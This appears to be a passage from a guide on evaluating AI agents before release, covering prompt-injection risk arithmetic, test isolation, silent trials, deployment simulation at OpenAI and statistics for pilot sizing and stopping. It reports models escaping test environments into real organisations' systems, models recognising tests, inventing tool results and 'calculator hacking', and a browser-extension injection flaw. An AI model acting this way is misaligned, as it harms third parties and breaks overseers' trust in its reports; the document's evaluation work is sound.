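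These tests also leave out flaws in the software around the model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that outside researchers had found one during the beta that let a hostile page send commands to Claude without the user seeing. Anthropic patched it after the researchers disclosed it in December 2025. *Claude's AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in July 2026, about a month before general availability, that researchers still saw an open weakness. Even a model that ignores every instruction in web pages offers no protection if the software presents an attacker's words as the user's own. The team therefore needs to do an ordinary security review as well as attack the model.

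### From attack success to expected harm

To turn an attack success rate into an estimate of harm, a team also needs to know how often users meet attacks and how often something stops the harmful action:

Expected successful attacks = encounters with hostile content × attack success rate × share of harmful actions that nobody stops

Suppose one page visit in 10 million leads to a hostile page, the agent visits 50 pages a day for each user, 11.2% of attacks succeed, and nobody stops the resulting actions. A pilot with 1,000 users would make 4.5 million visits in 90 days and meet 0.45 hostile pages on average, resulting in about 0.05 successful attacks. A million users would make about 18 billion visits in a year and meet about 1,800 hostile pages, resulting in about 200 successful attacks. A million users is realistic for such a product, since VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled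 zero-click prompt injection attacks* puts the extension's users in the millions.

This pilot would have about a 95% chance of recording no successful attack. Even if the agent had no defences and every attack succeeded, the pilot would still have about a 64% chance of recording none. A pilot that records no successful attacks therefore provides almost no evidence of how well the agent resists them. At the 11.2% success rate, the team would have to run the pilot for nearly five years to expect a single successful attack. Testers can launch hundreds of attacks in an afternoon.

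The assumed encounter rate is a guess, but there is some evidence to check it against. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Most were not dangerous to users. Many tried to make AI systems produce gibberish or to stop them from copying content. Even with pages from two additional sources, the researchers found only 141 that tried to make an agent run destructive commands and 10 that sought secret information. That is roughly one page in eight million, close to the assumed rate. But people don't visit pages at random, and a search of public pages misses private inboxes, where an attacker can choose the victim.

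The calculation also applies a success rate for skilled attacks to crude ones. Khodayari and colleagues tested models on injections from real pages. The models complied at most 8% of the time, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the text kept the page's structure. At a 1% success rate, a million users would suffer about 18 successful attacks a year instead of 200. The larger figure is more relevant if real attackers become as good as professional testers.

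Attacks may well become more common as an agent gains users, because a successful product is a more attractive target. Google found mostly crude injections when it scanned archived web pages, but the number in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The company expects further growth because agents are becoming more valuable and cheaper to attack. If a million users attracted enough attackers to make hostile pages 10 times as common, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 200 a year to about 2,000. The yearly harm would then be 10,000 times that of the pilot, with 1,000 times as many users.

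A pilot is much better at measuring the last part of the formula, the share of harmful actions that users approve. Anthropic's August 2025 tests ran in autonomous mode, so the 11.2% attack success rate does not account for users who would have refused a suspicious request. If approval requests stopped three-quarters of harmful actions, the 200 successful attacks would fall to 50. A team can estimate the share approved by planting harmless imitation attacks in the sessions of consenting volunteers and counting how many they approve. It should repeat the test after a few months, when approving has become a habit.

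Willison's objection looks strongest for people whom attackers have a reason to target. Among a million users, 200 successful attacks a year is one for every 5,000 people, and some of those would be trivial. But a finance director may receive 20 carefully written hostile emails in a month. If each had an independent 11.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 90%. The success rates for repeated attempts suggest that they are not fully independent, so the real chance may be lower, but still far too high for an agent that can make payments. A single average is therefore a poor basis for a release to both groups. The team could instead set a separate limit for high-risk accounts, or keep human approval for them after removing it for everyone else.

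### When the tests themselves do harm

Adversarial tests are usually safer than a pilot because they involve no real users, but this depends on keeping the agent inside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and Anthropic and Meta have since reported break-ins by their own models during testing.

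Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It had asked the models to break into fictional targets and told them that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A third broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

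Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It changed its mind in September, after finding a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026, and searching about 481 million transcripts. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. (Models can also recognise a test as a test.) The company acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether the target was real and no permitted way to succeed. In a later simulation of such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

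A sealed test might have prevented the break-ins, but some tests need a live connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there. These were all cybersecurity tests without the usual safeguards, and most agents will never be told to break into anything. Still, an ordinary email assistant can do damage in a badly isolated test, for example if a planted attack makes it forward real messages to a real address.

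Anthropic's account of what went wrong suggests several simple precautions. The company said it should have checked every route to the internet before the tests and watched the logs during them, and that a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have helped. A team testing an email assistant should use invented mailboxes and a mail server that cannot deliver outside the test. Before the first attack, the team should try to send a message out and confirm that it fails.

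## Predicting how often it will fail in ordinary use

After attacking the agent, a team still needs to know how often it will fail on ordinary requests, and it can't work that out from hard cases alone. Suppose testers write 200 awkward requests for an email assistant and it mishandles 20 of them. If requests like these make up one in 1,000 of what users send, they will cause about one failure in every 10,000 requests. If they make up one in 10, the same test result means they will cause about one failure in every 100.

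The team therefore needs a representative sample of real requests before the agent's mistakes can hurt anybody. It can run the agent alongside live work with its output hidden, or replay requests people made to an earlier version.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a system runs on live cases while nobody sees or acts on its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. On earlier data the model had scored 0.90 on a measure called AUC, meaning it ranked a blocked kidney above an unblocked one 90% of the time. On live patients it scored 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images all differed from the earlier data. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two sets of silent-trial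 data. No doctor had seen the bad predictions, so the failure delayed the work but did not affect any infant's care.

An agent's silent trial should record more than right and wrong answers. Xu and colleagues would log which functions the system would have used, which safety checks it would have triggered, when it would have passed a case to a person, and how often it disagreed with clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds delays, missing data and the number of patients the model was not meant for to this list. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance on silent trials in health care and wide variation in what people call them and what they report. A vendor's statement that its agent "passed a silent trial" therefore means little until the vendor explains what it measured.

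Silent trials suit systems that give one answer per case. They are less informative about agents, because an agent's actions change what happens next, and the trial tests very little after the first action in each chain. Suppose the email assistant would have offered a client a meeting on Tuesday, but the user, who can't see this, offers Thursday. The client replies about Thursday, so nobody learns what the client would have said about Tuesday or how the assistant would have handled that reply.

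Later steps matter because errors accumulate. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, and the errors are independent, it will make at least one error in about 18% of 20-step tasks. A silent trial can't show whether the agent would notice an error and recover or build on it. The errors also may not be independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves agents out of its reliability model because their memory and tools make each task depend on earlier ones.

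*AI as an intervention* recommends using off-policy evaluation alongside silent trials. This method uses past records to estimate what would have happened if people had followed the system's choices. For the email assistant, the team could look at cases in which users sent what the assistant would have sent. The method fails when the assistant would do something that no user ever did, and those are often the cases that worry people most. Xu and colleagues therefore say that success in a silent trial does not by itself justify switching a system on.

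### How deployment simulation works

A silent trial takes as long as the work it follows, so a team that wants three months of cases must wait three months. Deployment simulation is faster because a new model answers real requests from the past. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method at OpenAI. It has five steps:

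1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the instructions for the grader, a model that labels each reply. They then count. If the grader flags 30 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 30 per 100,000.
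5. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Freezing the grader prevents the researchers from redefining misbehaviour after they see the results. The fifth step makes the method unusual among safety tests because it publicly shows how wrong the forecast was.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment or encouraging self-harm, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and all API use. The main results are therefore about a chatbot with some tools and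 may not hold for an agent that spends an hour changing files.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. The first used "challenging prompts", real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already relied on these prompts for its published safety reports. The second used the previous model's rate of each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast for the new model.

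Deployment simulation clearly did better than the challenging prompts at predicting the direction of change. In 13 cases, a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, on which every model had a perfect score, so the prompts showed no change. Without that category, the gap is much smaller, at nine out of 10 against seven out of 10. The extremism misses still count, however, because the rate in actual use rose more than fivefold with GPT-5.4 while the test score stayed perfect.

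Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some categories are always far more common than others. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation for GPT-5.4 alone is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The more demanding test was whether the simulation could beat the assumption of no change, and overall it didn't. Williams and colleagues scored each GPT-5.4 forecast by how probable it made the count they later observed. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Some of the individual forecasts show why:

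| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

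The first row shows an excellent forecast. Dishonesty about tools tripled, and a team that saw the forecast would have known this before release. The last row shows the study's worst forecast, which was for calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

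OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary of the research, emphasised the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the no-change assumption in eight of these 11 categories, but in only three of the other nine. The categories with large changes are the right ones to care about, but nobody can identify them until after release. Selecting them also guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each. Still, a no-change forecast can never warn of a change, so a team may reasonably prefer a method that is no more accurate on average but sometimes correctly predicts that a rate will triple.

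The team also made some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the simulator and registered a second set on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The researchers later corrected two mistakes in their comparison figures, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. The simulation still gave better estimates than the challenging prompts overall (p = 0.047), but the researchers no longer treat that result as confirmatory.

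For a release decision, the size of the forecast errors matters more than the p-values. OpenAI put the median error at a factor of 1.5 and the largest errors at roughly 10 times that. Suppose a team's limit is 20 bad replies per 100,000 and its forecast is 10. With a median error, the true rate would be at most 15, which is under the limit, but with an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, it could be about 210. The team would need either a much lower forecast or a small first release to check the rate.

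The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested less. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, the audit found it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. For GPT-5.4, the researchers concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred more than about three times in 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least 10 times in the sample.

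### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulator differs from the real product, or because people ask the new model for different things. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 in the simulator on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulator. They then compared this run with the original forecast, which used the same model and simulator but users' conversations with GPT-5.2, to measure the difference due to the conversations.

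The simulator caused most of the large errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulator generated replies through a different system from the one that serves users, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging for the method because engineers can fix simulator errors, unlike errors caused by unpredictable users. Before trusting a forecast for a new version, a team can run a simple check by simulating the version already in use and seeing whether the results match the known rates.

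What users ask for still affects the failure rate. A single model's rates drifted from week to week, and for the typical category this drift was larger than the change from one model to the next. Changes to the model's instructions may explain part of the drift. Either way, the most recent conversations are probably the best ones to replay.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or it may behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. Replaying real requests should make tests harder to spot. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts of its own work as real use or as a test. It labelled as tests 98.9–100% of the transcripts from conventional tests, 5.38% of those from real use and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of those from simulated conversations. Conventional tests were usually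 recognisable by their format, such as a request for a file called "solution.py".

A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the models' written reasoning. In tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62–76% of transcripts, compared with 0.12% in real use. These tests are therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use, where it rarely reasons about oversight.

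The close match between simulated and real conversations may not hold in a real forecast, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that it had begun itself. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations and might notice the change of style. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the model that wrote a conversation affects how test-like it looks to other models. Replacing the conversation's last few messages did not remove the effect. The clearest differences were between models from different companies, so the problem may be small when a developer updates its own model and larger when a team switches suppliers.

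Models are also getting better at spotting tests. Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell test transcripts from real ones, using the same AUC measure as in the kidney trial. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. Some tests will stay easy to recognise however well testers disguise them. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the worst risks arise in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real life. Being given such a task is therefore good reason for a model to infer that it is being tested.

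### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the next reply depends on the outside world. The agent may need to search a mailbox or edit a file that has changed since the original request. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live versions would risk causing the harm the team is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate what each tool would have returned.

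They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. To make the invented results realistic, they gave the second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated version of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

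When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 using its own past tasks, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in real use. This is a good result for coding, though OpenAI had the full code for these tasks and the judge was a model. The researchers also made forecasts for the newer GPT-5.5 but did not report how accurate they were. An email assistant would be harder to simulate than a coding agent, because a team can restore an old copy of the code but cannot know how a client would have replied to a different email.

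Companies outside the leading laboratories can use a simpler version. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with simulated customers and tools that return made-up data in the right format. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than 10 minutes. The tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration before they reached customers. Nubank uses the simulation only to reject bad candidates, and bases release decisions on live results. This approach is probably right for most teams, since few will have as many past conversations as OpenAI from which to estimate a failure rate.

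Failure rates are hardest to predict when an agent gains new permissions. If the email assistant has only ever written drafts, the team can replay old requests through a new model and count how many of its drafts would have been harmful if sent. But there are no records of how recipients reply when the assistant sends its own mail, or of what users ask for once they know it can. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method still works after a step change in what a model can do. In the example ladder for the assistant, simulation would help most with a new model at an existing stage, and least with the move to sending without approval.

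### What outside auditors can do

Regulators and independent researchers don't have a developer's private records of user conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, whose users agreed to share their conversations in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to ChatGPT. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations gave forecasts that were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance (50%) but not by enough to settle a close decision.

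In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that predictions from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished work that isn't done, as in the rest. This is because about two-thirds of the conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which sometimes holds the only evidence of dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

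An outside auditor can roughly estimate how often a chatbot misbehaves, but can't yet do the same for an agent. Until someone publishes realistic records of agents at work, auditors will need access to a developer's data to check its forecast for an agent.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

A simulation can miss rare harms just as a small pilot can. If an agent does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. By the rule of three, finding no failures would rule out only rates above about three in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. Yet a product with 10 million conversations a day would average one catastrophe a day. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

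A larger sample soon becomes too expensive. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million runs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer rare failures from smaller samples.

A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produces a safe answer once might produce a harmful one if it is tried 10,000 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most requests, and most of the danger comes from the few with the highest probabilities. The highest probability in a sample of requests tends to rise in a regular way as the sample grows, so the researchers fit a line to the 10 highest values in a small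 sample and extend it to a larger one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 10<sup>6</sup>, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10<sup>4</sup>. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the sample grows tenfold. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase cuts the exponent by another third, so the riskiest request in 10,000 would have a probability of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. A test of 1,000 requests would probably show no failures, but after release somebody would soon find a request that fails more than once in 100 tries.

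Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. From samples of 900 requests they forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual value. This is precise enough to tell a serious problem from a negligible one, but not to enforce a strict limit. They never tested a forecast for a release more than about 1,000 times the sample size, so a forecast for billions of requests assumes the trend stays linear far beyond the data.

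The method also assumes that people will make the same kinds of requests after release as they did in the test. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption can fail, because attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that simply rewording a question about demeaning people for their gender, with no attempt at trickery, raised one model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. If a pilot's users phrase their requests differently from the public, the forecast can be badly wrong even when the calculation is correct.

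Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure the risk of a single request using fewer answers. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its answers, and count each one more or less heavily depending on how likely the original model was to produce it. They could estimate chances of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But the method needs the model's weights, which a company that rents its model through an API doesn't have, and they tested it only on single replies. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid using the weights by generating artificial prompts and moving step by step towards those that cause worse behaviour. They caution that their figures can be used to compare models but don't estimate how often anything will happen in real use.

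A more practical finding for most teams is that failures cluster. Kim and colleagues gave small models thousands of versions of the same school maths problems. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a model's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers needed up to 156 times fewer runs when they concentrated on inputs like these and then corrected for how common they are. Suppose the email assistant's mistakes cluster in messages that mention two time zones, which make up 2% of all mail. If the team tests 5,000 such messages and finds five failures, these messages cause about one failure in every 50,000 emails overall. The team would have to check about 250,000 randomly sampled emails to find five such failures.

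This method only works for clusters the team has found. A rare failure that depends on a new permission, or on a kind of request nobody has made yet, won't appear in the old conversations or the concentrated sample. For actions such as permanent deletion, where one failure in 10 million could be too many, requiring human approval is a better safeguard than a forecast.

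## How many uses a pilot needs, and when to stop it

Small pilots can easily miss rare harms. Before the pilot starts, the team should calculate which harm rates a pilot with no recorded harms would rule out, and decide how much harm would make them stop early.

### The rule of three

If every use has the same probability p of causing harm, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses in a row without harm is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

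(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

| Uses without harm | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harms this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Utah chose 250 and 1,000 patients for two stages of its prescription pilot, a total of 1,250. The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, notes that regulators want companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make a side effect look more common than it is. The guide also applies the rule to subgroups. If only 40 of 1,000 clean uses were in Spanish,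 the bound for Spanish speakers is about 7%.

The rule works for successes too. In the example ladder for the email assistant, one claim was that staff notice at least 95 of 100 planted errors. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the team would need staff to catch 59 planted errors out of 59. If staff missed one, they would have to catch 92 out of 93.

The team can also work out the pilot's size from the highest harm rate it would accept, which depends partly on the agent's benefits. A limit of one harm in 100 uses requires at least 300 uses without harm. But a single harm would fail a pilot of exactly that size. An agent that causes harm in one use in 1,000, a tenth of the limit, would still fail about 26% of the time. If the team allows one harm, the bound becomes about 4.7/n and the pilot needs about 475 uses, but the same agent would pass 92% of the time.

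The 3 in the formula comes from choosing 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula that lets researchers choose another level. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6, so 1,000 clean uses would rule out only rates above 0.46%.

### Why 1,000 uses can count as far fewer

The formula assumes that somebody would have noticed every harm. When a study reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many people they followed for how long. If people notice only half of the harms, 250 uses count as 125, and the upper bound doubles to 2.4%.

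Under-reporting can be much worse than that. According to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, investigators checking whether a drug has caused a side effect may multiply the observed cases by up to 10 to allow for under-reporting. Multiplying doesn't help when the count is zero, so the team has to reduce the number of uses it counts instead. If people notice one harm in 10, 250 uses count as only 25.

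The team can plant errors to estimate what share of harms people notice, but this estimate is uncertain too. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes crediting a safeguard only with the lower end of what its test results support. If reviewers find 20 of 40 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 50%, but the 95% lower bound is about 36%. Under this stricter rule, 250 clean uses count as 90.

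Repeated uses by the same person also provide less evidence than uses by different people, because a person tends to make similar requests each time. To adjust for this, statisticians often divide the number of uses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of uses per person and ρ measures how alike one person's uses are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If 100 people use the agent 10 times each and ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 2.8 and the 1,000 uses count as about 357. The upper bound then rises from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

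This correction is approximate because statisticians developed it for averages, and a pilot with no harms can't show how strongly harms cluster. A cautious team could also calculate the bound from the number of people, which here gives 3%.

These corrections combine. If people also notice only half of the harms, the 1,000 uses count as about 179, and the upper bound is 1.7%. A million uses could then cause 17,000 harms, compared with 3,000 in the table.

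Some weaknesses of a pilot remain however large it is. If a fault appears only when an email provider changes its message format, no use before the change will reveal it. An assistant that files a tax document in the wrong folder may do no visible harm until the tax deadline, so adding 10,000 users to a six-week pilot in summer would not reveal the error. More volunteers of the same kind give a more precise estimate of the harm rate among volunteers, but not among the general public.

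A pilot can also be too small to strain its safeguards, and running it longer at the same volume won't show how they perform at a higher one. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, reviewers can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the bad ones they see. They can check every refund when there are 300 a day, but only about a third when there are 1,644, so the share of all bad refunds they catch falls from 85% to 31%.

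The rule of three also ignores what the team knew before the pilot. A safety researcher makes this point in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adding that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. If an agent either is almost harmless or harms 1% of users, and earlier tests left a 50% chance that it is the harmful kind, 250 uses without harm reduce that chance to about 7.5%. If the tests had left only a 10% chance, the same pilot would reduce it to about 0.9%. Good adversarial tests and simulations therefore make a small pilot more convincing, provided they covered the same kind of harm.

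### When to stop early

If the team counts harms only at the end, a dangerous agent can keep hurting people for the whole pilot. But checking after every use will sometimes lead the team to stop a safe agent, because each check is another chance for a run of bad luck to look like a real problem.

Suppose an email assistant sends 1,000 messages without approval during a pilot. The team can accept one harmful message in 1,000 but not one in 100. After each message, it runs an ordinary statistical test of whether the harm rate is above one in 1,000, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It would pause the pilot if the first harm came within 51 messages, the second within 355 or the third within 817. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, the chance of an unnecessary pause during the pilot is about 11%, more than twice what the team intended, and it would keep rising if the pilot continued.

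With five looks at the data at the usual 5% threshold, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 14%. Group-sequential designs correct for this by setting the number of looks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each. The Pocock boundary brings the overall chance back to 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes it very hard to stop early, requiring a p-value below about 0.000005 at the first look, but relaxes the threshold to about 0.041 by the last.

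Always-valid tests let the team check the results whenever it likes. One simple version keeps a score, starting at 1, that compares the unacceptable harm rate (one in 100) with the acceptable rate (one in 1,000). Each harmful message multiplies the score by 10, because it is 10 times as likely at the unacceptable rate. Each harmless message is slightly less likely at that rate, so it multiplies the score by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The team pauses the pilot when the score reaches 20. If the true rate is one in 1,000 or lower, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the team checks.

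| Harmful message | The team pauses if it comes within the first |
|---|---|
| Second | 179 messages |
| Third | 435 |
| Fourth | 690 |
| Fifth | 946 |

If messages 60 and 150 are harmful, the score reaches about 26 and the team pauses the pilot. If the second harm comes at message 300 instead, the score is only about 7 and the pilot continues. Over 1,000 messages, this rule would pause an assistant with the acceptable harm rate about 2% of the time and one with the unacceptable rate about 97% of the time. At the unacceptable rate, the pause would come within the first 179 messages in about half of all cases.

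A single serious harm, such as sending a patient's records to a stranger, should be enough to pause the pilot. An agent that finishes the pilot without a pause hasn't necessarily passed. Three less serious harms spread widely across 1,000 messages would not trigger a pause, but they would leave an upper bound of about 0.8% on the harm rate, which may be well above the limit for expansion.

A team should pause a trial for harm on much weaker evidence than it would need to end the trial early for benefit, because an unnecessary pause usually wastes some time, while a missed danger hurts people. For harm, the team might accept a 10% chance of a false alarm and pause when the score reaches 10, which would happen if the second harm came within 256 messages. Early results that look good enough to stop for are often partly luck, so they tend to exaggerate the benefit. Stopping early also leaves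 less time for rare or slow harms to appear.

### Who watches the results

In large drug trials, an independent data monitoring board usually reviews the results while the trial is running and recommends whether to continue, change, pause or end it. Its members are typically doctors and statisticians with no stake in the product. They can see the results for each treatment group, but the sponsor and the researchers normally can't, because researchers who knew the treatment was doing badly might enroll different patients or judge their outcomes differently.

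The board agrees on its stopping rules before the trial but uses judgment in applying them. It might let the trial continue past a boundary if the harm was mild and probably unrelated to the drug, or stop it before a boundary if another trial had just reported deaths. A board for an agent pilot would need similar freedom, for example to recommend a pause when somebody publishes a new attack, even if no pilot user has encountered it.

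An agent can do a lot of damage between monthly board meetings, so software should halt it automatically when it crosses a harm boundary. The board should decide whether to restart it, because product staff who have promised a launch date are poorly placed to judge whether a run of bad emails was just bad luck.

The board needs to see what happens to people as well as how accurate the agent is. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, point out that a medical model can stay accurate but stop helping patients if staff no longer act on its alerts. They want a worrying trend to trigger a formal study of the model's effects where necessary.

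### Driverless cars: what a very large record can show

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier than human drivers. This figure comes from using the rule of three in reverse, dividing 3 by the human death rate.

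A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

By June 2026, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had covered almost the same distance, driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance (about 180 instead of 1,020), and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of 58).

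Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to compare deaths alone. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance. Injury crashes are hundreds of times more common, so differences in them show up much sooner. A team piloting an agent can similarly count near misses, such as harmful drafts that users caught, but these are useful only if they rise and fall with the real harms.

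The comparison is observational, so its result depends on how fairly Waymo matched its cars with human drivers. The company used crash records from the same areas and gave more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It also adjusted for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about three-quarters.

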